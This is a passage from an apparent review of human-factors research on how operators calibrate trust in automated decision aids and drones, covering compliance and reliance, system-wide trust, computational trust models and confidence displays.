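So people don't treat the two aids differently merely because false alarms are louder. A difference in overall trust doesn't explain it well either, since the questionnaires showed no clear difference. (With 68 people spread over several conditions, a modest one could have escaped notice.)

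Participants complied more with the miss-prone aid, relied more on the aid prone to false alarms, and reported trusting the two about equally in questionnaires. A researcher who had only one of these measures would therefore reach a different conclusion about which aid people trust more. The results are compatible because a participant can think both aids are mediocre and still know that the miss-prone aid's alerts are usually right and that the other aid's silence usually means nothing is wrong.

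### What compliance shows about trust

*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, an earlier flight-simulator study with 88 participants, treats compliance and reliance as two kinds of trust, one in signals and one in their absence. It argues that false alarms reduce compliance by lowering trust, whereas misses reduce reliance in some other way. The proposed reason is that an alert gives the operator an obvious choice, while she can go on relying on a silent aid without ever deciding to.

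Yamani reports the same pattern in the drone experiment. Trust ratings statistically accounted for the effect of errors on compliance, but not on reliance. This supports the idea that compliance is the better guide to trust, but doesn't prove it. The experimenters controlled the errors but only measured trust, so something else that changed along with trust could have produced the link between trust and compliance.

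A more basic problem with both measures is that an operator can produce the pattern the model predicts without using the aids at all. Yamani defines compliance as agreeing with the aid when it gives a signal, and reliance as agreeing with it when it doesn't. An operator who trusts neither aid in the first table, ignores both and reads the gauge perfectly will still agree with 56% of the false-alarm-prone aid's alerts and all of the miss-prone aid's. She will also agree with all of the false-alarm-prone aid's silences and 56% of the miss-prone aid's. This is fairly close to what Dixon and colleagues' students did.

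How far this applies to Jackson and colleagues' results depends on how easily their participants could judge a collision for themselves. When operators can see the raw data, researchers need to know whether the operators looked at it before responding. Schuler counts this checking as a third response, alongside accepting and rejecting what the aid indicates. In the meta-analysis, operators checked more when the aid was worse, and misses may have prompted more checking than false alarms (p = 0.08).

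Okamura's point about expected utility applies to alerts too. Suppose a needless avoidance manoeuvre reduces utility by 1 unit and a collision reduces it by 20. If an alert has a chance p of being genuine, obeying it is better when 20p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/21 (about 5%). An operator who knows that barely half of the alerts are genuine should still obey every one of them if she has no time to check. Her compliance rate would be 100%, but she would not be over-trusting the alerts.

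Ratings of trust predict compliance only loosely. *Transparent systems, opaque results* found a correlation of 0.45 between trust and compliance with an aid's advice, so differences in trust accounted for about a fifth of the variation in compliance (0.45² ≈ 0.20). Participants followed 75% of the correct advice and 68% of the wrong advice.

A better test would ask the operator separately how likely an alert is to be genuine and how likely a silence is to be correct, because a single rating of the aid can hide over-trust in one and under-trust in the other. If she answered 75% and 80% for the false-alarm-prone aid in the first table, she would be over-trusting its alerts, which are right 56% of the time, and under-trusting its silences, which are always right.

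### Rarer errors and estimates of reliability

Yamani acknowledges that error rates of around 30% are unrealistically high for a collision aid, and describes a follow-up in which the automation is highly reliable. Participants monitor flights while entering data, and respond to a simple recurring signal that measures their workload. The follow-up is also meant to measure how ready they are to intervene.

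The follow-up runs on MPATH, software that NASA developed to study people who control aircraft remotely. *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station* (Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues, 2023) describes the software. Yamani presented the follow-up as current work, without results.

Rare errors make an experiment more realistic but make its measurements harder. If an aid is right 99% of the time, an operator has a 61% chance of seeing no errors in 50 events. Until the first error, an operator who thinks the aid is perfect may behave identically to one who correctly thinks it is right 99% of the time. When errors do occur, each participant gives one or two informative responses, compared with the 32 that Dixon and colleagues got from each student.

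The operator has the same difficulty as the researcher, since she too must judge the aid from its errors. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how people estimate a decision aid's reliability as their exposure to the aid and the noticeability of its errors vary. It assesses the calibration and sensitivity of these estimates. Sensitivity here presumably means how well the estimates follow differences in reliability, not d′.

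Longer exposure may not be enough. An operator who notices every false alarm but only half of the misses will see 40 errors from the false-alarm-prone aid in the first table and 20 from the miss-prone one. She will estimate their reliability at 60% and 80%, although the two are equally reliable. Another thousand events will make her more certain of these estimates but will not correct the error.

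Trust also depends on how recently errors occurred. In *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, people drove a simulated farm vehicle with an imperfect collision-avoidance system, and those who had experienced errors more recently rated its reliability and their trust in it lower. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites studies in which people underestimated imperfect automation, possibly because they had expected it to be perfect. Since unnoticed misses raise estimates of reliability and recent or surprising errors lower them, there is no reason to expect the same bias with every aid.

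An aid's reliability can also drop unannounced. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment in which 60 people used aids that started at 75% or 90% reliability and then either stayed the same or dropped by 5% or 10%. It tracks how many people had reported a change after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 trials.

Even an ideal observer would need many trials to detect a drop in an aid's accuracy. An aid that falls from 90% to 80% makes about four errors in 20 trials instead of two, but an aid still at 90% will make four or more about 13% of the time by chance. Over 100 trials, the expected numbers of errors are 20 at 80% and 10 at 90%, and an aid still at 90% would make 20 or more only about once in 500 times. It is therefore reasonable for an operator not to notice the drop within 20 trials.

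### When one drone's errors lower trust in another

With several drones, the operator also has to keep track of which one made which errors. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, a master's thesis at Old Dominion University, Jackson (2026) studied people who monitored two drones flying to their goals while also managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. The experiment compared 60% with 90% reliability, and false alarms with misses.

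Having a low-reliability drone present made people trust and use the better drone less. Jackson calls the better drone "perfectly reliable", so the experiment probably paired a drone that made no errors with one that was right either 60% or 90% of the time. Jackson concludes that participants used system-wide trust, which means they trusted the machines as a group, so one machine's errors lowered their trust in the others. The alternative is component-specific trust, where people judge each machine by its own performance.

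Researchers first found this effect with gauges on a single aircraft. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reports that Keller and Rice (2010) had people fly a simulated drone while two aids each monitored a gauge. An unreliable aid lowered trust in its reliable neighbour. The unreliable aid made up half of that system, so later experiments made it a smaller share. Rice and Geels (2010) used four gauges and found the effect again.

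In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) increased the number of gauges to eight, with one aid that was right 70% of the time and seven that were always right. People still complied with and relied on the seven perfect aids less than they should have. False alarms spread more distrust than misses did, as measured by both compliance and reliance. One possible reason, suggested by Jackson and colleagues' result, is that the false alarms were easier to notice.

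Outside the laboratory, it is often reasonable to judge one machine by another's errors. Two drones of the same model run the same software and carry the same sensors, so a fault in one is evidence about the other. System-wide trust is an error in these experiments because the experimenter made the machines independent, and participants may have no way of knowing that.

This defence is limited, because people judge the machines' trustworthiness as a group even when they know more about them. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, gave participants information and feedback about four aids. The participants performed better, but their rates of agreement with the aids still followed a largely system-wide pattern.

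Distrust also spread between devices that have little in common. Rice and colleagues asked 94 people to imagine an airline flight. Those who were told that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake also gave lower ratings to the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and even the seat's video screen. A second survey, of 120 people, found the same for a rental car with a faulty fuel light. In both surveys, people who said they felt more negative about automation failures lost more trust in the devices that had not failed. The events were imaginary, so the ratings show how readily people generalise from a failure, but not what an operator would do.

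The effect seems to depend partly on whether the machines appear to be separate. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, simulated a smart home whose parts used either one voice or four. When one part became less reliable, people's trust in all the parts changed if they shared a voice, but with four voices people lost trust only in the less reliable part. The number of voices did not affect how people used the system. Experience may also matter. In a simulation that Dolan (2024) reported in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, an unreliable drone did not lower fighter pilots' trust in the others.

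### Over-trust and under-trust at the same time

Suppose an operator supervises one drone that is right 90% of the time and another that is right 60% of the time. If she pools her trust in them completely, she expects each to be right 75% of the time, the average of the two. She then under-trusts the better drone and over-trusts the worse one, each by 15 percentage points.

Her own skill determines which of these errors does harm. If she would be right 70% of the time by hand, she leaves both drones on automatic because she thinks each is more accurate than she is. Over 20 checkpoints, the worse drone gets 12 right, where she would have got 14. If she would be right 80% of the time, she takes over from both, and gets 16 of the better drone's 20 checkpoints right where the drone would have got 18. A program like Okamura and Yamada's would flag her for over-trust in the first case and under-trust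 in the second, although her beliefs about the drones are the same in both.

Partial pooling is probably more realistic. If w is the weight that she gives to the group, then

trust in one drone = (1 − w) × its own reliability + w × the group's average reliability

With w at 0.5, she believes the drones are right 82.5% and 67.5% of the time. Both beliefs are still wrong, but she now makes the correct choice for each drone whether she is right 70% or 80% of the time by hand, so her choices no longer reveal the errors.

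The balance between under-trust and over-trust changes with the size of the group. In the experiment with eight aids, the average reliability was about 96%. An operator who trusted every aid at that average would under-trust each of the seven perfect aids by less than 4 percentage points and over-trust the bad one by 26. In a large fleet, the greater danger would be over-trusting a single bad drone because of the good record of the rest.

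There is much less evidence that a better drone raises trust in a worse one. Jackson found lower trust in the better drone, and the gauge experiments likewise concentrated on the perfect aids. Distrust may spread more easily than trust, in which case the worse drone would lower trust in the better one without being trusted any more itself. An experimenter could test this by pairing a 60% drone with a perfect one for some operators and with another 60% drone for others. If operators average across the two drones, they will trust the 60% drone more when it is paired with a perfect one. If only distrust spreads, they will trust it equally in both pairings.

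Such an experiment would need separate ratings for each drone. If the operator who pools completely were asked how much she trusts the pair, she would answer 75%, their average reliability, and would look perfectly calibrated. The experiment would also need to collect ratings repeatedly, as in simulations with four drones, to show whether her trust in one drone falls just after another makes a mistake.

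## Trust ratings after every trial, and models that estimate trust

Experimenters can follow an operator's trust through a mission by asking her to rate it after every trial. Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, did this in a simulated surveillance mission with four drones. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, then used the ratings of 39 participants to build a model that predicts trust from the drones' successes and failures. With a good enough model, a program could detect over-trust without constantly asking the operator for ratings.

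### The four-drone surveillance task

Participants steered the drones with a joystick and searched the drones' images for threats. Each task had its own display, and participants could see only one at a time, so they had to keep switching. An automatic detector also checked the images and alerted them to threats. The researchers set its reliability at 70%, 80% or 90%.

Participants first practised steering for 30 trials, then practised both tasks together for eight trials that included examples of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. The main session had 100 trials, and the whole experiment took about an hour. After every trial, participants rated the drones' reliability, their trust in the automation and their confidence.

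Trust changed at first but settled as people gained experience. According to Guo and Yang, the earlier study modelled the average operator's trust as moving a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to its final level on each trial. For example, if trust starts at 50 and moves a tenth of the remaining distance to 80 each time, it reaches 53 after one trial and 55.7 after two.

Yang and colleagues also found that the average of all the ratings measured trust over the whole session better than a questionnaire at the end. But an average can hide miscalibration. If an operator's trust falls steadily from 1.0 to 0.6 while she uses an 80% reliable detector, her average is 0.8, which looks perfectly calibrated even though she over-trusted the detector early on and under-trusted it later.

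Trust can also settle at the wrong level. The ratings of the drones' reliability would show this most directly, but Guo and Yang modelled the trust ratings instead. They followed Lee and See in defining trust as an attitude, so a trust rating of 0.6 doesn't necessarily mean a participant expects the detector to be right 60% of the time.

Guo and Yang's model also doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses. It counts hits and correct rejections as successes and both kinds of error as failures, so ten false alarms lead to the same prediction as ten misses. In Jackson and colleagues' experiment, the two kinds of error lowered trust by similar amounts but had different effects on compliance and reliance. A program that used only Guo and Yang's model couldn't predict whether an operator was about to ignore an alert or to stop relying on the detector when it gave no alert. The type of error may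 also affect trust. According to the 2017 study, a more transparent aid may reduce the "cry wolf" effect, in which operators start to reject a system after repeated false alarms.

### How far one success or failure moves trust

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, used a memory task without drones to measure how trust changes after a single piece of good or bad advice. Seventy-five people looked at 150 pictures and then completed 40 trials. In each trial, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received advice from an automatic aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and chose again. The program told them whether their final answer was correct, which also revealed whether the aid had been right. They then rated their trust from 0 to 100.

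| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice lowered trust about three times as much as correct advice raised it. Correct advice raised trust more when participants had first picked the wrong picture, and wrong advice lowered it more when they followed it and made a mistake than when they ignored it. Yang and colleagues regard these differences as irrational.

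Some of this may be reasonable. A person who finds a picture easy and sees the aid get it wrong may conclude that the aid fails even on easy questions, which is worse than failing on hard ones. The comparison between following and ignoring wrong advice is also not randomised. People are more likely to follow advice when they trust the aid, and high trust has further to fall.

By the end, people trusted the more reliable aids more. This table compares their last rating with their scores on two questionnaires they filled in afterwards, all apparently out of 100.

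| Aid's reliability | Last trust rating | 12-item questionnaire | 8-item questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 57 | 51 | 53 |
| 80% | 74 | 54 | 56 |
| 90% | 82 | 65 | 72 |

If we read the last ratings as estimates of reliability, the average participant under-trusted all three aids by 6 to 13 points. The 12-item questionnaire gives a shortfall of up to 26 points when read the same way, but it asks about qualities such as deceptiveness and integrity, so its score is not an estimate of how often the aid is right.

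The averages also don't show that some people over-trusted the aid. Trust ratings for the 70% reliable aid had a standard deviation of 26 points. If they followed a bell curve, about 30% of people gave ratings above 70.

Robohub's *building better trust between humans and machines* describes a memory experiment by Yang and Hölttä-Otto in which people tended to under-trust highly reliable aids and over-trust highly unreliable ones. With experience, their trust came closer to the aids' actual reliability. The limits of the rating scale could explain part of this pattern. When an aid is right 95% of the time, a careless rating can be at most 5 points too high but up to 95 points too low, so random errors lower the average rating, just as they raise it for a very unreliable aid.

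Researchers can make ratings less ambiguous by asking about reliability instead of trust. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* treats beliefs about accuracy as an important part of trust and studies how those beliefs change with experience. It describes earlier experiments in which people estimated an aid's reliability each time they saw whether it was right.

### Guo and Yang's beta model

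Trust can't keep rising by the same amount after every success. With an average gain of 1.5 points and an average loss of 4.3, a 90% reliable aid would add about 90 points over 100 trials, pushing most people past the top of the scale because they don't start near zero. Guo and Yang's model avoids this because the changes in trust shrink as a person gains experience with the aid.

The model represents trust with a beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each value between 0 and 1 is. Two numbers determine its shape. The first, α, grows with good experiences, and the second, β, grows with bad ones. Predicted trust is the mean of the curve:

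predicted trust = α / (α + β)

The model adds a fixed amount, w_s, to α after each success and a fixed amount, w_f, to β after each failure. Each operator has her own w_s, w_f, and starting values of α and β.

Suppose an operator has α = 9 and β = 3, and each success adds 1 to α while each failure adds 2 to β. Her trust is 9/12 = 0.75. A success raises it to 10/13 ≈ 0.77, and a failure lowers it to 9/14 ≈ 0.64. Much later, she might have α = 90 and β = 30. Her trust is still 0.75, but a success now leaves it at about 0.75 and a failure lowers it only to about 0.74.

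A failure can move trust further than a success even if the operator weighs them equally. If both weights were 1 in the first example, a success would raise trust by 0.019 and a failure would lower it by 0.058, three times as much. An operator who expects the drone to be right three times out of four learns more from an error than from another correct result. So the threefold difference in the memory experiment doesn't by itself show that people overreact to errors. The ratio of w_f to w_s is a better test, and Guo and Yang found that w_f was generally larger.

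This ratio also determines where trust settles. If r is the drone's reliability, then after many trials trust approaches

r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

When successes and failures have equal weight, trust settles at the drone's reliability, r, and the operator is perfectly calibrated. When a failure counts twice as much as a success, trust settles at 0.82 for a 90% reliable drone, 0.67 for an 80% reliable drone and 0.54 for a 70% reliable one. More experience won't correct this under-trust, because the operator keeps giving failures too much weight. These values are fairly close to the average final ratings in the memory experiment (0.82, 0.74 and 0.57), although those ratings came from a different task and only 40 trials.

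### How accurately the model predicts trust

Guo and Yang tested the model on each participant in turn. Their program learned typical parameter values from the other 38 people and adjusted those values to fit the participant's ratings in the first 10 trials. After that, it received one rating every 10 trials and predicted the others.

The root-mean-square prediction error, an average that gives extra weight to large mistakes, was 0.072, or about 7 points on a 100-point scale. The error was 0.101 for a time-series model that Lee and Moray published in 1992, and 0.139 for OPTIMo, a 2015 model by Xu and Dudek. Both of these models update their trust estimates with a linear rule, so they don't capture how trust settles, and their predictions can fall below 0 or rise above 1 unless the program limits them to that range.

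The comparison is a little unfair to OPTIMo, which normally also uses the operator's behaviour, such as when she intervenes. Guo and Yang removed that information so that all three models would estimate trust from the drones' performance. They also didn't test the simplest alternative, a model that assumes trust stays at the operator's last rating. Such a model might work well once trust has settled.

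More frequent ratings improved the predictions. The error was 0.085 with one rating every 25 trials and 0.059 with one every 2. Lengthening the training period from 5 rated trials to 40 helped less, reducing the error from 0.076 to 0.068.

The model assumes that the drone's reliability never changes, which limits its use for a drone that does badly in storms. Suppose the operator with α = 9 and β = 3 completes 100 trials in sunshine with a 90% reliable drone. Her α is then 99, her β is 23 and her predicted trust is 0.81. After 20 trials in a storm, with 10 successes and 10 failures, her α is 109, her β is 43 and her predicted trust is 0.72, far above the drone's reliability of 0.5 in the storm. Some operators may adapt this slowly, as many people did in the pothole experiments. But the model gives the same prediction for an operator who stops trusting the drone as soon as she hears thunder.

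### Three types of trust change

Some of the 39 participants didn't fit the model well. Guo and Yang grouped people by the size of their prediction error and their average level of trust (on a logarithmic scale), and found three types:

- Bayesian decision makers changed their trust in response to the drones' performance and then settled.
- Oscillators had trust that kept swinging up and down.
- Disbelievers reported low trust throughout.

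The model's prediction error is one of the two measures that define the groups, so people are classed as "Bayesian decision makers" partly because a Bayesian model predicts their trust ratings well. The name is not in itself evidence of how they reason.

Four participants almost always reported very low trust. Since the detector was right at least 70% of the time, this looks like severe under-trust. But they may have distrusted automation on principle and given low ratings while still using the detector.

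Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, studied the types in a larger group of 130 people, who took a survey measuring 28 aspects of their personality and attitudes, then did a simulated surveillance task with an automatic threat detector. The same three types appeared, with 91, 25 and 14 members. Disbelievers were the least likely to follow the detector blindly, which suggests that their low ratings reflected real doubts.

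The types differed in seven of the 28 characteristics, including neuroticism, extraversion and how well people expected the technology to perform. If none of the 28 mattered, we would expect one or two to pass the usual statistical test by chance, so some of these links are probably real. But they don't yet help much with prediction. Chung and Yang used the seven to predict each person's type and were right 70% of the time, the same as if they had put everyone in the largest type, which included 91 of the 130 people.

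With an accurate forecast before a mission, a program could monitor a likely disbeliever for under-trust and rely less on the beta model for a likely oscillator. At present, a few trust ratings during training would be more informative than a personality survey.

### Trust passed between teammates

An operator may also hear about a drone from a colleague. *TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023), short for "trust inference and propagation", extends the beta model to teams in which people learn from each other.

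The test used 15 pairs of people and two drones, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%. In each of 15 sessions, the program randomly gave one drone to each person, who used it to check 10 locations for threats. Afterward, a screen showed how many locations the drone and the person had got right. Each person then rated her trust in the drone she had used and sent the rating to her teammate, who rated her own trust in that drone without having used it in that session.

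In the model, an operator compares her teammate's rating with her own. If the teammate's is higher, she adds to α, and if it is lower, she adds to β. The amount is

personal weight × trust in the teammate × difference between the ratings

Suppose an operator has α = 8 and β = 2 for a drone, so her trust is 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8. Her teammate rates the drone at 0.6, which is 0.2 lower. She trusts the teammate at 0.9, and her personal weight is 5. She adds 5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.9 to β, and her trust falls to 8/10.9 ≈ 0.73.

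The model's error was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one, compared with 0.085 and 0.107 for a version that ignored what teammates reported. Guo and colleagues tested both versions on the same ratings they had fitted them to, and the full model has two more parameters for each person and drone, so we would expect it to fit better anyway. A test on new sessions would be more convincing. Participants also saw their teammate's rating just before giving their own, and some may have moved towards it out of politeness.

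Sharing ratings doesn't necessarily improve calibration. A teammate who used the 60% drone when it happened to perform well will pass on her over-trust. Operators may also count the same evidence twice, which the formula doesn't account for. If an operator's rating influences her teammate's, she may later treat the teammate's rating as fresh evidence even though it partly reflects her own.

### A model of what operators remember

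In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (2021), Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues simulated an operator's memory and derived the operator's expectations from the experiences stored in it. They used ACT-R, a general computer model of human memory and decision-making, with its standard settings, and did not fit it to anyone's trust ratings.

Operators looked for a red circle in an overhead drone image. In each trial, the operator first chose one of two helpers. An automatic assistant instantly showed an arrow, which pointed towards the target 70% of the time. A human "Commander" was always right but took five seconds. Before choosing, the operator saw how old the drone's data were, how many sensors had detected the target, or both. The assistant failed whenever the data were more than 24 hours old or only one sensor had detected the target, so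 an operator who saw both facts could learn to predict every failure.

For each experience, the model stores what the operator saw, what she chose and what happened. When a new trial begins, it combines the results of similar past trials to estimate how long the search would take with each helper, and it picks the faster one. Recent and frequent experiences have more influence. A memory's strength falls with the square root of its age, so an experience four times as old is half as strong. In Guo and Yang's model, by contrast, a success from the first trial counts as much as a recent one.

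Lebiere and colleagues then compared the model's estimate of the assistant's general reliability with the ratings of people who had done the task.

| What the operator saw | People's rating | Model's estimate | Assistant right when the model chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of data | 75% | 77% | 77% |
| Number of sensors | 74% | 80% | 79% |
| Both, as text | 82% | 80% | 82% |
| Both, as a graphic | 80% | 81% | 82% |

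The assistant was right in 70% of trials, so both the people and the model seem to over-trust it by 4 to 12 points. But the last column shows that when the model used on-screen information to avoid the assistant's likely failures, the assistant was right in about 80% of the trials where the model chose it. Someone who rates it at 80% may be accurately describing her own experience. Before researchers call her rating over-trust, they have to decide whether to compare it with the assistant's reliability in all trials or only in those where she used it.

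In this model, choices are an imperfect measure of trust. Lebiere and colleagues simulated an attack that made the assistant fail in more trials, lowering its reliability from 70% to about 63%. The model chose the Commander 8 to 12 percentage points more often, but its estimate of the assistant's reliability stayed between 74% and 82%. When they concentrated the attacks in the first third of the trials, the model chose the Commander more often still, yet its final estimates were 81% to 83%. Estimating trust from choices alone would therefore suggest a loss of trust that a rating at the end might not show.

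These attack simulations had no human participants, so their results are predictions to test on people. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) also used simulated operators whose trust follows rules written into the program. Such a simulation can show what those rules imply, but not whether a real operator would over-trust a drone.

### Estimating trust with fewer ratings

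In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the number of ratings by grouping people who respond in similar ways. Their 51 participants supervised a team of simulated robots that searched a 50-kilometre square for 30 survivors, and also did subtraction problems for extra points. Participants decided how widely the robots spread out. A wider formation covered the area faster but detected survivors less reliably.

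Participants reported changes in their trust in steps of 5 percentage points. If 45 seconds passed without a report, the program paused the search and prompted them for one. Each person did two full sessions, and Williams and colleagues fitted their models to the first and tested them on the second.

The model calculates trust one step at a time:

next trust = A × current trust + B × performance + G

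Performance is the robots' recent rate of finding survivors relative to a benchmark based on the whole session. A, B and G have one set of values when performance is good and another when it is poor, so trust can rise and fall at different rates.

The researchers found three groups among the 49 people, which they called ambivalent (29 people, 59%), pessimistic (16, 33%) and optimistic (4, 8%). Pessimists lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, while optimists did the opposite.

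In the second session, the largest error for any person was lower with each group's model than with a single model for everyone. For pessimists and optimists, it was also lower than with models fitted to each person. Williams and colleagues attribute this to the individual models fitting quirks of the first session. Another explanation is that the largest of four errors will usually be smaller than the largest of 51, even if the model is no better. Comparing average errors for the same people would be fairer.

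Strangely, B is negative in the pessimists' model whether performance is good or poor, so within each condition, predicted trust falls as the robots find survivors faster. Perhaps the pessimists judged the robots by something other than how fast they found survivors, such as how the formation moved.

Williams and colleagues' model also links trust to the supervisor's interventions, which are her changes to the formation. This link is hard to interpret because adjusting the formation was her job. A supervisor who narrows it may doubt the robots' ability to detect survivors, or she may have noticed signs of a survivor nearby.

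*Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, also from 2025, uses a task with a more direct sign of doubt. Participants work with a simulated system that looks for troops in data from up to nine satellites and is right either 67% or 84% of the time. They can accept a classification or ask to review it, in which case the system shows them three pieces of data and its confidence. A program can record these requests without interrupting anyone. But frequent requests can reflect well-calibrated trust, because someone who knows that a third of the classifications are wrong has good reason to review them often.

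### What a program would need during a mission

All these models need information that is easier to get in a simulator than on a real mission.

| Model | Needed before the mission | Needed during the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and Yang | Ratings from earlier operators and about 10 rated trials from this one | Whether each detection was right, and occasional trust ratings |
| Guo and colleagues | Enough ratings to fit each operator's response to each drone and to her teammate | Each drone's results and the ratings that teammates exchange |
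| Lebiere and colleagues | A description of the task's cues, choices and outcomes | What the operator saw, which helper she chose and how the search went |
| Williams and colleagues | A rated session that shows which group the operator belongs to | The robots' rate of finding survivors |

Guo and Yang's model requires the most, because somebody has to establish quickly whether each detection was right. When a drone misses a threat, the operator may find out days later or never. Lebiere and colleagues' model needs less of this information, since the operator finds out whether an arrow was wrong when she follows it. But the published results compare the model with groups of people. To detect one operator's over-trust, a program would have to give the model her history and check that its estimates matched her beliefs.

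A program would also need to estimate the drone's current reliability. Suppose it checks 20 detections in a storm and finds that 10 were right, which gives an estimate of 50% with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. If its estimate of trust is typically wrong by 7 points, the combined uncertainty is about 13 points. Trust would then have to exceed reliability by roughly 26 points to be fairly strong evidence of over-trust. The operator in the earlier storm example, with predicted trust of 0.72, would have a gap of 22 points, just short of that threshold.

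Okamura and Yamada's program avoids this delay because it starts with the information that the drone performs badly in storms. Combining the two methods might work better than either alone. The weather would indicate the drone's reliability, and a trust model would estimate what the operator believes, including mistaken beliefs that haven't yet affected her choices.

### What repeated rating may do to trust

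Williams and colleagues warn that frequent ratings can disrupt the interaction that researchers want to study. A participant in the four-drone task had to stop 100 times to answer three questions each time. A real operator wouldn't get these breaks from switching between steering and checking images.

Rating trust after every trial may also change how an operator judges the drones, because she has to think about whether the detector was right. Without the question, she might go straight back to steering and not notice a miss. Regular ratings could therefore make her better calibrated than an operator who isn't asked for them, and a study that uses them could underestimate how common miscalibration is.

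Repeated ratings can also produce patterns that don't reflect trust. A participant who has just learned that the aid was wrong may lower her rating because she thinks the researcher expects it. After dozens of similar questions, she may leave the slider near its last position to save effort, which would look as if her trust had stabilized. Yang and colleagues measured trust with a single question after each trial of the memory experiment, and acknowledge that one question may not capture every aspect of trust.

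Guo and Yang's result for less frequent ratings doesn't show whether asking about trust changes the ratings, because they gave the model fewer ratings but still had participants rate their trust after every trial. To measure that effect, researchers would have to assign some people to rate their trust after every trial and others only every 25 trials, then compare the two groups' ratings at the same points. A third group with no ratings until the end would show whether being asked about trust also changes how often people follow the detector.

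## What helps operators correct their trust

A program that detects over-trust or under-trust can try to correct it by showing the operator the drone's confidence, a warning or an explanation. It can show these constantly, before a decision or after a mistake. Researchers have tested several combinations of content and timing, mostly in experiments without drones.

### Displaying confidence all the time

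The simplest approach is to keep the automation's confidence on the screen. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested this with 30 instructor pilots in a moving simulator of a crewed aircraft, not a drone. A neural network helped the pilots detect and handle icing in flight. Half knew only how reliable this aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. Each pilot flew 28 approaches.

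Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. These estimates are better evidence of calibration than a change in behaviour, because they show how closely pilots' beliefs matched the aid's performance.

The display also had a drawback. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports that a common strategy among these pilots was to reject all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was correct. If an aid chooses between two options and its low-confidence advice is right 60% of the time, an operator who always does the opposite will be right only 40% of the time. She would do better to check low-confidence advice before deciding whether to follow it.

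The pothole drone's reliability indicator was also always visible, yet most people kept using the drone in their first storm after good weather. This doesn't directly contradict the icing result, because McGuirl and Sarter had a comparison group without updates, while the pothole experiments had no group without the indicator.

The tasks also differed in ways that probably made the pilots' display more useful. A pilot who responded wrongly to ice could tell from the aircraft's behaviour, but Okamura and Yamada never showed the pothole inspectors the correct answers. The pilots had 28 approaches to learn what the confidence level meant, while the pothole analysis covered only nine checkpoints after the storm began. The pilots were professionals practising something that could kill them in real life, while the pothole inspectors were volunteers who could finish sooner by leaving the work to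 the drone. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so we don't know which mattered most.

### Confidence levels for individual decisions

Tatasciore and colleagues tested confidence information with 131 students who managed uninhabited vehicles, some of them aerial drones, but didn't fly them. In each of 200 missions, the students chose the better of two vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. An automated aid recommended one and was right 75% of the time. For about half of the students, the aid also labeled its advice "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Highly confident advice was right 90% of the time and somewhat confident advice 60% of the time. The researchers explained these levels in training.

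The confidence levels made no overall difference to accuracy, decision time, workload or trust, although students did use them. They accepted 91% of correct advice when the aid was highly confident and 87% when it was somewhat confident. But they also rejected less of the wrong advice when the aid was highly confident (64%, compared with 74% when it was somewhat confident), so the benefit and the harm roughly cancelled out.

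The students also had little to gain from the confidence levels. Going by these percentages, they were right about 88% of the time on missions with highly confident advice, slightly less than the 90% they would have scored by accepting all of it. A perfect decision-maker with a d′ of 2, about the same as the students', would be right 87% of the time without the confidence levels and 89% with them. An operator who can already judge each case fairly well doesn't learn much from a rough confidence level. The pothole inspectors stood to gain far more, because in the storm the drone's reliability fell well below their own.

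Tatasciore and colleagues also varied how much of the aid's reasoning the students could see. In half of the missions, charts showed how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. Students accepted 91% of correct advice with the charts and 86% without them, but they rejected wrong advice at nearly the same rate, 73% with the charts and 72% without. The charts reduced under-reliance but barely reduced over-reliance, even though a careful reader could have found the aid's mistakes in them.

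Confidence displays can also seem harmful when they aren't. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss had 41 students look for targets in simulated radar images, without controlling a drone. An aid reported a target with 25%, 50% or 75% confidence. These figures matched how often a target was really there, so it made sense for students to report targets more readily when confidence was higher. With clear images, their false-alarm rate rose from 0.26 at the lowest confidence to 0.63 at the highest. Spain and Bliss describe this as a cost of the display and compare it to automation bias.

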